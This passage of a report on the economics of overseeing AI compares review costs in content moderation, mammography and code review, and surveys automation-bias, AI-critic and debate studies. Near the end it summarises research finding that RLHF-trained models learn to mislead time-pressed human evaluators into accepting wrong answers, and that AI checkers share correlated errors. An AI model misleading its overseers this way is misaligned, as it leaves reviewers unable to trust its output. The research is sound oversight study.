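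Revenue is also only a rough measure of the harm a model can do. A small company with a powerful model could cause as much damage as a large one and have less money to pay for it. The Act partly addresses this by requiring every developer above the computing threshold, whatever its revenue, to publish basic information about its models and report serious incidents. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* (2026) says only a handful of models now exceed that threshold, and cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. As computing gets cheaper, more of these models may come from firms below the revenue threshold, which are exempt from the audit requirement.

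Large firms may also be more willing to comply. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) argues that companies with more revenue in the EU have more reason to pay the fixed costs of its rules rather than leave, and that firms in an oligopoly are more likely to stay because each has more customers. Concentration can thus help sustain per-system oversight, and the cost of that oversight in turn adds to concentration.

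### Shared audits and monitoring

The entry formula assumes that every firm pays the whole of F, but a firm can instead buy oversight from a specialist that serves many clients. Suppose a monitoring tool costs $4 million a year to maintain. A market with S = $100 million then supports five firms if each maintains its own tool. A vendor could instead maintain one tool for all the firms and spend another $200,000 a year on each client. If it charges only enough to cover its costs, each of N firms pays $4 million / N + $200,000, and the market supports 14 firms paying just under $500,000 each. With two vendors, each maintaining its own tool, the market supports ten firms paying $1 million each.

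The saving depends on what the vendors charge. A single vendor could raise its fee almost to $4 million, the cost of doing the work in-house, and the market would return to five firms. Vendors have large fixed costs of their own, so oversight services may become concentrated as well. Johnson and colleagues found that average use of privacy-compliance vendors more than doubled in the seven months after the GDPR took effect, though from a very low level. The two largest vendors' share of that market rose from 84% to 87% in the first week.

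Public facilities can also spread the cost. An analysis on the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform puts the cost of complying with the AI Act for small and medium-sized firms at €301,200, or €229,444 if they use the EU's innovation hubs and testing facilities. This 24% saving is worthwhile but much smaller than the one in the example, presumably because each firm still has to do much of the work itself.

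Auditors of advanced AI may be scarce at first. Before Illinois passed its law, the technology trade group CCIA argued that no credible network of independent AI auditors existed yet, according to Tech Jack Solutions. TechNet, another industry group, objected that private auditors would have to make highly subjective judgments, WTOP News reports. Both groups represent companies that the law may affect, but the shortage is plausible because the law requires auditors to have access to technical expertise in the safety of the most advanced models.

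The size threshold may make the shortage worse. If only a few developers need an audit, auditors have to recover the cost of their expertise from those few, and have little reason to develop a cheaper service for smaller firms. An auditor with five possible clients can also hardly afford to lose one. The Act bars auditors and developers from having a financial interest in each other and forbids payment that depends on the audit's results, but the developer still chooses its auditor and can switch the next year.

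## What reviewing one item costs in moderation, radiology and code

The $2 cost of a check in the earlier examples was invented. Real checks cost from about one cent, when a moderator in Colombia judges a social media post, to tens of dollars, when an engineer reads a colleague's change to a program. Few sources record both the reviewer's time and its price, so several estimates here combine a time from one source with a price from another.

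### Seconds per post

Moderators decide whether posts, images and videos break a platform's rules. Many work for outsourcing firms in poorer countries, and most of the evidence about their pace comes from their own accounts. Zeale's *Reports detail conditions for Kenyan workers training AI and moderating content* draws on accounts that workers published through a project called the Data Workers' Inquiry. The workers reported earning about $1.50 an hour and having 50 seconds for each item, so one decision cost about 2.1 cents in wages.

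In Colombia, people who moderated TikTok for the outsourcing company Teleperformance told the Bureau of Investigative Journalism (TBIJ, 2025) that they were paid $10 a day. Another Colombian moderator, whose firm worked for Meta and TikTok's owner ByteDance, reported 700 to 1,000 cases a shift at 7 to 12 seconds each, according to IHRB's *Content moderation is a new factory floor of exploitation*. These figures don't fit an ordinary shift, because 1,000 cases at 7 seconds take less than two hours. Perhaps the times cover only the quick cases, or moderators spend much of the day on other work. Over an eight-hour shift at $10 a day, the caseload implies 29 to 41 seconds and 1.0 to 1.4 cents in wages per case. Counting only the 7 to 12 seconds would give 0.2 to 0.4 cents, but the employer pays for the whole shift.

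Moderators in India have a target of around 1,500 items per eight-hour shift, or 19 seconds each, according to the University of Queensland's *Judgement call* (2025). They often take the quickest items first, which can leave harmful posts online. Gizmodo's *YouTube moderators reportedly review up to 300 pieces of content every day* reports that former YouTube moderators, some of whom have sued the company, say it expected 100 to 300 pieces a day with an error rate of 2% to 5%. Over an eight-hour day, that allows roughly two to five minutes each.

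Base wages can understate the cost of a check. TBIJ puts the base wage of Meta's outsourced moderators in Ghana at £65 a month, but a Ghanaian worker in Altiorem's *The hidden human cost of content moderation and data labelling* received 72% of his income as a bonus. If both figures applied to the same person, total pay would be about £232 a month. The platform also pays for the outsourcing firm's supervisors, offices and profit. If the firm charged five times the wage, the Kenyan check would cost the platform about ten cents.

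The EU's Digital Services Act requires online services to report on their moderation at least once a year, and the first reports in a common format were due in February 2026, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity on content moderation* (2026). TikTok had 3,738 human moderators for the EU in the first half of 2026 and removed about 104 million uploads, 94.1% of them without human review, Social Media Today reports. The other 6.1 million removals come to about 13 per moderator per working day. Moderators also review posts that they leave up, so this figure doesn't measure their pace.

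### The same videos judged by people and by AI

*AI vs. Human Moderators* (Levi, Levi and colleagues, 2025) compared the costs of human and AI review on the same 1,500 videos from TikTok, YouTube, Facebook and Instagram. The researchers work at Zefr, a company that helps advertisers keep their ads away from unsuitable videos. Professional reviewers and six AI models classified the videos, looking for drugs, for death and war, and for children's content. Nobody watched more than the first 60 seconds of a video.

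The reviewers' time cost $974, or 65 cents per video. The models cost between $25 and $459. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, one of the two most accurate, cost $28, or 1.8 cents per video. If a person also checked every video that Flash-Lite classified, oversight would make up 97% of the total cost, compared with 70% for the more expensive GPT-4o.

The human reviewers were more accurate, with an F1 score of 0.98 against 0.91 for Flash-Lite. F1 combines the share of flagged videos that were risky with the share of risky videos that were flagged. The underlying rates imply that Flash-Lite misjudged about 158 videos and the reviewers about 41. Having people review every video therefore prevented about 117 errors for $974, which is worthwhile if an error costs the firm more than about $8. But the benchmark was a senior colleague's recheck of a sample, so the reviewers' score doesn't reflect errors that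 the whole team shares.

Levi and colleagues suggest using AI as a first filter, because Gemini 2.0 Flash caught 98% of the risky videos, compared with 97% for human reviewers. The filter saves less than those rates suggest, because Flash also flagged about 23% of the harmless videos. On a platform where one video in a hundred is risky, people would still have to watch almost a quarter of all uploads. Averaged over all uploads, their review would cost about 15 cents each, four times the cost of running Flash.

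Text is much cheaper for AI to classify. *Toxic Ink on Immutable Paper* (2025) priced the screening of a 1,000-byte message on the Ethereum blockchain with several models, and the cost ranged from $0.0000347 to $0.00445. The Kenyan moderator's 2.1 cents is 600 times the lowest figure but about five times the highest. An early comparison found ChatGPT more accurate than crowd workers at about a thirtieth of the cost, according to *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?* (2026). As recently as 2022, an expert told TBIJ that the computing needed to moderate video with AI was prohibitively expensive, but three years later Zefr was paying about two cents a video.

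### Radiology, where some programmes already pay twice

Many European breast-screening programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram. The second radiologist checks a person's judgment rather than a machine's, but this adds a cost of r to every case, just as routine human review of AI does.

Skaane, Bandos and colleagues (2013) timed readers in a screening trial in Oslo. Reading a mammogram took 45 seconds on average, or 91 seconds with tomosynthesis, a stack of thin image slices through the breast. Assuming a radiologist costs $200 an hour, these reads cost $2.50 and about $5. A second read costs the same again, and the readers then have to discuss doubtful cases. If two readers discussed 7% of the examinations for five minutes each, that would add $2.33 per woman screened, almost as much as a second read of the mammogram alone.

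American readings took longer. Dang, Freer and colleagues (2014) measured 1.9 minutes for a screening mammogram and 2.8 minutes with tomosynthesis. Part of the difference may be that US practices usually rely on a single radiologist, who also dictates a report.

The price of a read can be much higher than the reading time multiplied by the radiologist's wage. In 2025 Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, valued the radiologist's own work at about $25 for a screening mammogram, $44 for one with tomosynthesis, and $7 for a two-view chest X-ray. At 1.9 minutes per read, $25 is nearly $780 an hour, so the fee presumably also covers reporting, interruptions and responsibility for a missed cancer. Depending on which figure we use, r for one mammogram ranges from $2.50 to $25.

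### A company that doubled its code

Software developers check one another's work through *pull requests*. A developer proposes a change to the shared code, and a colleague reads it, comments, and approves or rejects it. At Google, the median developer reviewed four changes a week and spent 2.6 hours a week reviewing, according to *Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018). Dividing the medians gives roughly 39 minutes per change, or $65 if an engineer costs $100 an hour. These figures date from before AI wrote much code.

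*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyses 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. The company had several hundred engineers and paid for AI coding tools without limits on use. In June 2025 its chief technology officer asked engineers to double the number of merged pull requests (those accepted into the shared code) per person within a year. Pull requests per active developer rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. By then, the company labelled about 90% of them as AI-authored.

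To estimate how much of this came from AI, they compared each developer's output before and after the developer began using the tools, and accounted for the general trend using colleagues whose AI use did not change in the same months. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started, then kept growing with use. Their preferred estimate of the total gain is 1.46 times. Two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with people who hadn't yet adopted, give average gains of 14% and 18%, and the 18% gain is not statistically significant. He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows over time. Developers also chose when to adopt AI and how heavily to use it, so those with more work may have used it more.

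The increase doesn't appear to come from gaming the target. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, whereas splitting work into pieces would have made it smaller. Features and bug fixes grew faster than routine maintenance, and extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain.

The company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewed them, so the number per reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share with a substantive human review, which He and colleagues define as one that includes a written comment, fell from about 39% to 21%.

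The table scales the early volume to 100 pull requests and applies the reported shares, because the change is easier to see in counts than in percentages.

| What people did | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approved without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| Did not review | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

People commented on about two thirds more pull requests than before, while the number no person looked at grew ninefold. Catalini and colleagues' model predicts this growth in both verified and unverified work. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while approvals without comment roughly doubled.

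He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. They describe the share of pull requests that merged as essentially flat, although a footnote shows it fell from 91% to 85%. Changes that undid an earlier change fell slightly as a share of all changes, but their number per developer rose about 1.4-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests. Developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the week after an AI-authored change than after other changes, but they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature, so they may simply have been busier. None of these measures covers faults that surface months later or code that has become harder to maintain.

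The study measures waiting time, not how long reviewers worked. AI-authored pull requests took about 20% longer from first human review to completion than other pull requests by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. They drew about 9% more comments but no more rounds of revision. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of pull requests with a substantive review took at least 63 hours from first commit (the first saved change) to merging. That threshold rose to about 114 hours at the peak and was still around 73 in 2026. The company's overall times recovered mainly because more changes skipped substantive review.

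### More code but few more releases

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, so that few people in the comparison group would already be using AI. They estimated the combined effect of three generations of tools, from those that automatically complete lines of code to agents that work unsupervised.

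| Stage of production | Output after adopting all three generations of tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (published versions) | 1.3 times |

Each stage passes on only part of the gain from the one before. Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which every stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two, which means that more code is a poor substitute for the people who handle it. If the earlier stage's output rises by a factor A and people's effort stays the same, the next stage's output rises by a factor of

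(θ × A⁻³ + 1 − θ)^(−1/3),

where θ is how strongly the stage depends on the earlier one, from 0 to 1. The exponents follow from the elasticity of 0.25. Suppose θ is 0.5. When the earlier stage produces 2.8 times as much, the next stage produces 24% more, and even an unlimited supply of code would raise that to only 26%. Once human effort is the limit, further improvements in writing code achieve almost nothing.

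In their model, when AI produces work by itself, usable output is the smaller of what the AI produces and what people have time to review. If reviewers get through 1.5 pull requests an hour, two hours of review yield three usable pull requests, whether the AI wrote three or thirty. This makes the review time needed proportional to output, and unreviewed work worth nothing.

The company that He and colleagues studied instead merged unreviewed work, and about a third of its pull requests had no human reviewer by April 2026. Human review limited the company's output only while the company required it. Demirer and colleagues' model can represent the choice to merge unreviewed work as full automation of the stage, in which AI output needs no human review, but it can't show whether that choice was wise.

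The GitHub results do not show that review is the main bottleneck either. Between a pull request and a release, someone also has to decide what is worth building, make the parts work together and judge when a version is ready. Users may also be a bottleneck. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in three of the four marketplaces they examined, but no increase in total use of new apps during the first three months after launch. Many of these apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them.

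### The costs compared

The table converts the measurements to US dollars per item. The review costs use the assumed hourly rates for radiologists and engineers, except in the US mammogram row, which uses Medicare's fee. In the two rows on posts, the AI cost is GPT-4.1's price for screening a 1,000-byte message.

| Item and place | Source and method | Reviewer's time | Review cost r | AI cost a | Cost share of oversight |
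|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post, Kenya | Zeale; workers' accounts | 50 seconds | $0.021 | $0.0007 | 97% |
| Post, Colombia | IHRB and TBIJ; workers' accounts | 29–41 seconds | $0.010–0.014 | $0.0007 | 94–95% |
| Video, four platforms | Levi and colleagues, 2025; reviewers' time × hourly rate | Not published | $0.65 | $0.018 | 97% |
| Mammogram, Norway | Skaane and colleagues, 2013; timed reads | 45 seconds | $2.50 | – | – |
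| Mammogram, US | Dang and colleagues, 2014, for time; Medicare, 2025, for fee | 1.9 minutes | $25 | – | – |
| Code change | Google, 2018, for time; He and colleagues, 2026, for AI cost | About 39 minutes | $65 | $19 | 77% |

If an AI reading of a mammogram cost $1, oversight would make up 71% of the total at the Norwegian cost and 96% at the US fee. So people do account for most of the cost of a reviewed decision, as in the models with a fixed review cost, even where moderators earn $1.50 an hour.

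They are a less reliable guide to the direction of change. In He and colleagues' data, spending on the coding tool Claude Code rose from $42 per developer per month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, or from about $1.60 to $19 per pull request. If a review cost $65 throughout, oversight's share of the combined cost fell from 98% to 77%. Part of the rise in spending reflects developers switching from another tool, Cursor, whose cost isn't included in these figures, and some of the spending went on work that never became a pull request. But the rise fits Gundlach and colleagues' finding that the best models cost more to run each year. Developers moved to tools that do more work per request, while a moderator's task stayed the same.

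Review cost also varies with the material. In Oslo, tomosynthesis doubled reading time, although it can add a couple of hundred image slices to the four pictures of a standard mammogram. Reading time grew far more slowly than the number of images, so the exponent γ in the earlier formula for longer tasks is well below 1 here. Code may be different, because a reviewer can't scroll through an argument as a radiologist scrolls through slices. Demirer and colleagues' estimates imply about seven times as many lines of code per pull request. Even if many of those lines never reach a reviewer, a cost per pull request measured in 2018 is probably too low for 2026.

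A constant r may also be an average over easy and hard items. Suppose nine posts in ten take a moderator 10 seconds and the tenth takes two minutes. The average is 21 seconds, close to the Indian target. If an AI filter removes the easy posts, the remaining ones take two minutes each, nearly six times the old average. A firm that still budgets 21 seconds per post will need more moderators or get hasty decisions. This would be a reason to expect r to rise as AI takes over more of the work.

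### Waiting and scarce reviewers

At the company He and colleagues studied, a doubling of pull requests per reviewer led to longer queues, more silent approvals and more unreviewed changes. In economic models, a shortage of reviewers usually raises their pay until demand falls. That may have happened to pay at this company too, but the study has no data on it. In radiology, a fixed fee such as Medicare's can't rise with a shortage, so patients would probably face delays.

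Queues can lengthen quickly when reviewers are nearly fully occupied. In the simplest standard model, with one reviewer and random arrivals, the average time from submission to completion is the average review time divided by the share of time the reviewer is free. If reviews average 39 minutes, an item takes 3.25 hours on average to come back when the reviewer is busy 80% of the time, and 13 hours at 95%. The average labour cost per review is $65 in both cases.

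Whether waiting for a review costs more than the reviewer's labour depends on how much each hour of delay costs the firm. The slowest tenth of substantively reviewed changes took about 10 hours longer in 2026 than before the surge. If the labour for a review costs $65, the extra wait costs more than the labour when delay costs the firm over $6.50 an hour. At the peak, when the extra wait was 51 hours, the threshold would have been about $1.30 an hour. Delaying a fix for a fault that is losing sales easily costs more per hour than either threshold, but delaying a tidied code comment probably doesn't.

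In moderation, much of the harm from delay falls on others rather than on the platform. A threatening post that stays up for a day harms the person it threatens, while the platform saves only the expense of hiring enough moderators to decide sooner. The liability share λ therefore applies to delay as well as to errors, and a platform that counts only its own costs will keep its queue too long.

### What a cheap review may have missed

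These figures measure what firms spend on review, and a low figure can mean that reviewers are efficient or that they aren't checking. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) separates the two in a simulated task, in which reviewers could look up the figures in a draft before it went to a client. When the instructions gave the drafter's error rate as 3% but it was really 30%, reviewers looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, compared with none of 40 when the instructions gave the true rate. A wrong figure reached the client in 22.5% of the misinformed reviewers' drafts and in none of the others. The misinformed reviewers saved 21 minutes of checking per draft, but wrong figures caused an average of 135 minutes of damage per draft, at 600 minutes each. The instructions set these minute values, which aren't measured working time.

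The silent approvals at the software company don't show whether anyone read the change, just as the claims handler's record of approving 99 claims in 100 doesn't show whether anyone read the claims. Merge rates don't help, since a lenient reviewer merges more. In screening, too, the cost of a read doesn't indicate its value. Skaane and colleagues found about six cancers per 1,000 women with mammography alone, so at $2.50 a read the first reader costs roughly $410 per cancer found. If a second reader found one more cancer in every 2,000 women, each additional cancer would cost $5,000 to find. To decide whether that is worthwhile, the programme has to know how often the second reader is right when the first is wrong, which it can't learn from reading times or fees.

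Rechecking a sample helps only if the sample is large enough. *Counting the Bandages* recommends about 3 / q audits in a row without an error before declaring review unnecessary for a type of task, where q is the error rate below which skipping review is acceptable. For q = 1%, that is 300 audits, which at the costs in the table would come to about $6 for posts in Kenya, $195 for Zefr's videos and $19,500 for code. At the software company, where the median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month, 300 careful reviews would be a month's output for 100 such reviewers.

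## What experiments show about AI-assisted review and independent judgment

A firm that finds full review too expensive can have AI read everything first and pass only the suspicious items to a person. Suppose 5% of items contain an error, the AI flags 80% of those items and 10% of the sound ones, and a person catches 80% of the errors in whatever they read. Of 1,000 items, 50 contain errors, and the AI flags 40 of those along with 95 sound items. The person then reads 135 of the 1,000 items and catches 32 errors, or 64%. The person would catch 40 by reading all 1,000.

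The person could also read everything without seeing the flags, and then someone could take another look at each item that the screener flagged and the person passed. If the two miss errors independently, both miss only 20% × 20%, or 4%, so the firm catches 96%. (This assumes that the extra look always settles the disagreement correctly.)

| Arrangement | Items read per 1,000 | Errors caught | Review cost per caught error |
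|---|---|---|---|
| Person reads everything | 1,000 | 40 (80%) | 25r |
| Person reads only flagged items | 135 | 32 (64%) | 4.2r |
| Person reads everything without the flags, then disagreements get another look | 1,103 | 48 (96%) | 23r |

The screener's favorable averages leave out the cost of the errors it lets through. Going from reading only the flagged items to full review catches eight more errors for 865 more reads, or about 108 reads per error. If a check costs $2, the screener is free and the firm bears every loss, then reading only the flagged items is cheapest when an uncaught error costs between about $8 and $121. Above $121, it is cheapest to have the person read everything and use the screener as a second reader. Full review without the screener is never cheapest, because taking a second look at items where the person and the screener disagree catches eight more errors for about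 $26 each.

These figures depend on the person and the screener missing errors independently. Suppose the person catches 90% of the errors the screener flags but only 40% of those it misses, which is still 80% overall. A person who reads only the flagged items then catches 72% of errors instead of 64%, while the independent second look catches 88% instead of 96%. When the person and the screener tend to miss the same errors, the AI is therefore a better filter but a worse second reader. Catalini and colleagues' warning about AI that checks AI concerns its use as a second reader.

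The example also assumes that people read just as carefully when they can see the AI's answer, which leaves out *automation bias*, the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion against one's own evidence. The example also treats the person's 80% as permanent, although someone who reads about a seventh of the items gets much less practice.

### Breast screening in Sweden

The best evidence that AI can reduce the work of review without reducing detection comes from the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial, which randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to two groups between April 2021 and December 2022. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, an AI system gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the score, and the system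 also marked suspicious areas on mammograms scored 8 or higher.

In *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025), radiologists made 61,248 readings in the AI group and 109,692 in the control group, or 44% fewer with AI. The AI group still had more cancers detected, 338 against 262, and almost the same number of false alarms. This works out to 181 readings per cancer found with AI and 419 without. At the Norwegian cost of $2.50 per reading, readings cost $2.89 per woman with AI and $5.19 without, so AI support lowers the total cost as long as the system costs less than $2.30 per woman.

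Because a higher detection rate at screening doesn't prove that fewer dangerous cancers are missed, researchers count interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The trial was designed to show that AI support was at most 20% worse, and it narrowly succeeded, since the confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates, 0.65 to 1.18, stays just below the limit of 1.20. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening found, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. Specificity, the share of healthy women whom screening cleared, was 98.5% in both groups.

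The gain in sensitivity is hard to interpret. Random assignment should have given the two groups about the same number of cancers. Screening found 76 more in the AI group, but the rates imply only about 11 fewer interval cancers (82 against 93), so the other 65 or so would probably not have come to light before the next screening. Some were presumably dangerous cancers caught early, and some might never have caused harm. Of the 76 extra cancers, 23 were in situ, meaning that they had not spread into the surrounding tissue. Later screening rounds could separate the dangerous cancers from the harmless ones, but the trial covered only one round, as AJMC (2026), a US health-care publication, points out. AJMC also notes that less experienced radiologists might get different results.

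MASAI supports a more cautious use of AI than the screener in the worked example. At least one radiologist read every mammogram, and the AI only removed the second reading where the risk seemed low. The trial therefore doesn't support a firm leaving 86% of its items unread. It also compared AI-assisted reading with double reading, which few firms have ever done.

The radiologists in MASAI saw the AI's score, so their judgments were not independent of it. Karin Dembrower and colleagues at the Karolinska Institute in Stockholm tested a more independent arrangement by replacing one of two separate readers with AI. According to the radiology news site AuntMinnie, one radiologist with AI did as well as two radiologists and produced fewer false positives. AI alone also matched the two radiologists, which makes it harder to justify keeping the remaining radiologist on the basis of detection only.

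### When the AI's suggestion is wrong

Trials like MASAI measure the average effect of AI, including on the cases it gets right. Other experiments deliberately give radiologists wrong suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks, with suggested ratings they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

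| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got fewer than half right when the suggestion was wrong. The trade publication Diagnostic Imaging reports that the radiologists never rated the mammograms without suggestions, so the size of the drop is uncertain. They might have misjudged some of the 12 anyway.

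In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten readers from the British breast-screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases without AI and then again with AI six weeks later. The set included 14 cancers that the AI had missed. On those, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. On 14 healthy cases that the AI had wrongly marked, specificity rose from 21% to 39%. The readers were therefore misled by the AI's misses but dismissed many of its false alarms.

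Suppose people in the worked example reacted the same way and read all 1,000 items with the flags in view. They would catch about 4.4 of the ten unflagged errors instead of 8. If they caught flagged errors at their usual rate, they would catch 73% of all errors, compared with 80% when reading alone. They would have to catch 89% of the flagged errors to get back to 80%. Reading the 865 unflagged items would cost almost 200r per error caught. A person who reads everything with the AI's answer in view can therefore cost the firm nearly as much as an independent reader and add little to the filter.

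The laboratory setting probably exaggerates the effect. Nearly a quarter of Taib and colleagues' cases were cancers that the AI had missed, which are rare in ordinary screening. Every reader also did the unaided round first. Eye tracking recorded slightly fewer fixations per second on the missed cancers with AI than without it (0.44 versus 0.47), a difference that can hardly explain the whole fall in detection. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* calls the work a pilot study and quotes the researchers' advice to interpret it with care.

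In an earlier eye-tracking study, also led by Jessie Gommers, twelve radiologists read 150 examinations, half of them with cancer. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) reports that with AI they were more accurate overall and spent more time on regions that contained real lesions. HealthManagement reports that their eyes also covered less of the breast. This narrower search helps if the AI marks the right place, but otherwise it hurts accuracy.

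Explanations may not protect radiologists from AI errors either. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes an experiment in which researchers secretly shifted 30% of an AI system's ratings by one category and sometimes added a heatmap of the image areas behind the rating. As the title suggests, such a display can make an error more convincing. But only six radiologists took part, two at each of three levels of experience.

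Readers also miss a larger share of cases when a disease is rarer, Jeremy Wolfe, a vision researcher at Harvard, told Diagnostic Imaging (2025). About 0.4% of North American women at screening have cancer, he said, and removing half of the cases would raise that only to 0.8%. In the worked example, the screener raises the share of items with errors much more. About 30% of the items it flags contain errors, compared with 5% of all items, so people may catch more than 80% of the errors in flagged items. Only 1.2% of the items it passes contain errors, and a person who checks those may catch a smaller share.

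According to Wharton's summary, professional norms alone can't keep reviewers attentive when AI rarely fails. The prevalence effect partly supports this claim. But the Swedish radiologists working without AI found about three quarters of the known cancers in a group where only 7 women in 1,000 had one, so professionals can keep finding rare things. Reviewing an AI that errs once in 10,000 items would be a harder test.

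### When advice and judgment overlap

Dratsch and Taib found that radiologists trusted the AI too much when it was wrong. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked whether radiologists give the right weight to AI advice in general. They recruited 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays from 324 patients, and varied whether each radiologist saw AI predictions, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. They scored the answers against the combined opinion of five specialists, since most chest conditions have no definitive test.

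The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet giving the radiologists its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average. Clinical history, which the AI lacked, reduced their average error by 4%. The radiologists moved towards the AI's predictions. Their accuracy improved when the AI was confident that a condition was absent but fell when it was uncertain, and the two effects cancelled out.

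Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to radiologists giving the AI too little weight and treating its prediction as separate evidence, although it came from the same X-ray they had just read. Suppose a condition is present in 10% of patients, a radiologist who has seen the X-ray puts the chance at 40%, and the AI predicts 25%. Because 25% is above the 10% base rate, a radiologist who treats the prediction as independent evidence will raise the estimate. In the model that best fits the experiment, the radiologist's own judgment gets a weight of 0.88 and the AI's evidence a weight of 0.26 (both on a log-odds scale), which raises the estimate from 40% to 48%. But the AI's lower prediction was based on the same image, so the estimate should probably have fallen. In the data, radiologists raised their estimates when the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, where correct reasoning would on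 average have lowered them.

This finding is consistent with the studies of automation bias, because a radiologist can give an AI too little weight overall and still adopt some of its mistakes. The average effect of AI help then depends on how often the AI is wrong. The effect also varied between radiologists, 48% of whom improved with AI.

Because radiologists combined the AI's predictions with their own judgment so poorly, Agarwal and colleagues conclude that a hospital should usually assign each case to either a radiologist or the AI, and rarely to a radiologist with AI advice. They estimate that assisted reading would be the best choice for many more patients if radiologists used the predictions correctly. The experiment used an image classifier published in 2019. A stronger one would make the AI alone the best choice for more patients, unless radiologists learned to use it better.

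### AI critics for code and text

In software, a critic can point to the exact line it objects to, so a person can check the objection. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model called CriticGPT to criticise code that ChatGPT had written. So that they would know where the errors were, they had contractors insert bugs into ChatGPT's answers and write the criticism a careful reviewer would have made. The trained critics caught more bugs than paid human reviewers did, and found hundreds of errors in training data that people had rated flawless.

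The critics also reported bugs that didn't exist. Teams of a person and a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone but made fewer false claims, so the person mostly helped by removing false alarms. This is useful because false alarms account for 95 of the 135 items read in the worked example. A screener that raised half as many would cut the reading to about 88 items without reducing detection.

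An AI critic can't help reviewers if its training has taught it to sound right whether or not it is. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) compared language models before and after training on human approval. People with limited time to check were more likely to accept wrong answers from the trained models, by 24 percentage points on questions about a text and 18 on programming problems, although the training had not made the models better at the tasks.

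Debate sets two AI systems against each other, which gives each a reason to expose the other's mistakes. In the experiment that produced the rise from 60% to 88% mentioned earlier, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had two models argue for different answers to a question about a story. The human judge could not read the story but saw the arguments and quotations from it. Debate works well when the judge's main problem is missing information. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) used weaker models as judges and found mixed results when the judge could see everything the debaters saw, as a code reviewer usually can.

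*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, random mistakes would match a third of the time. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. Buying an AI checker from a different company is therefore a weak guarantee that its errors will be independent. A person may have different blind spots from these models, but the study didn't test this.

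More recent studies of code and agents provide more evidence about speed than about error detection. The interface in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* made people faster but not meaningfully more accurate. The company that He and colleagues studied planted no errors, so nobody knows what share its AI reviewer catches.

### Paying people to overrule the AI

If people follow AI advice partly because it saves them effort, better pay for independent judgment might help. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, start from a rational person who can either accept the AI's answer or work out their own. The person accepts the AI's answer whenever

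AI's accuracy ≥ own accuracy − effort cost / (reward for a right answer + penalty for a wrong one).

Suppose a right answer earns 6 pence, a wrong one costs nothing, and the effort of thinking is equivalent to losing 1 penny. Someone who is right 80% of the time will then accept the answers of any AI that is right at least 63% of the time. With a bonus of 1.25 pence for each correct independent answer, they will accept the AI's answers only if it is right at least 80% of the time. Real people responded to this bonus, which rewards deciding without the AI, whereas Bastani and Cachon's contracting paradox concerns pay for careful checking.

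The experiment had 180 online participants classify up to 30 distorted images in five minutes. They saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and could accept the answer or choose their own. Each group of 60 had a different pay rule, with the same maximum of £1.80:

| Pay rule | Accepted the AI's answer | Images finished | Accuracy | Accuracy where people usually beat the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
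| 6p per correct answer | 50.5% | 25.4 | 64.3% | 49.9% |
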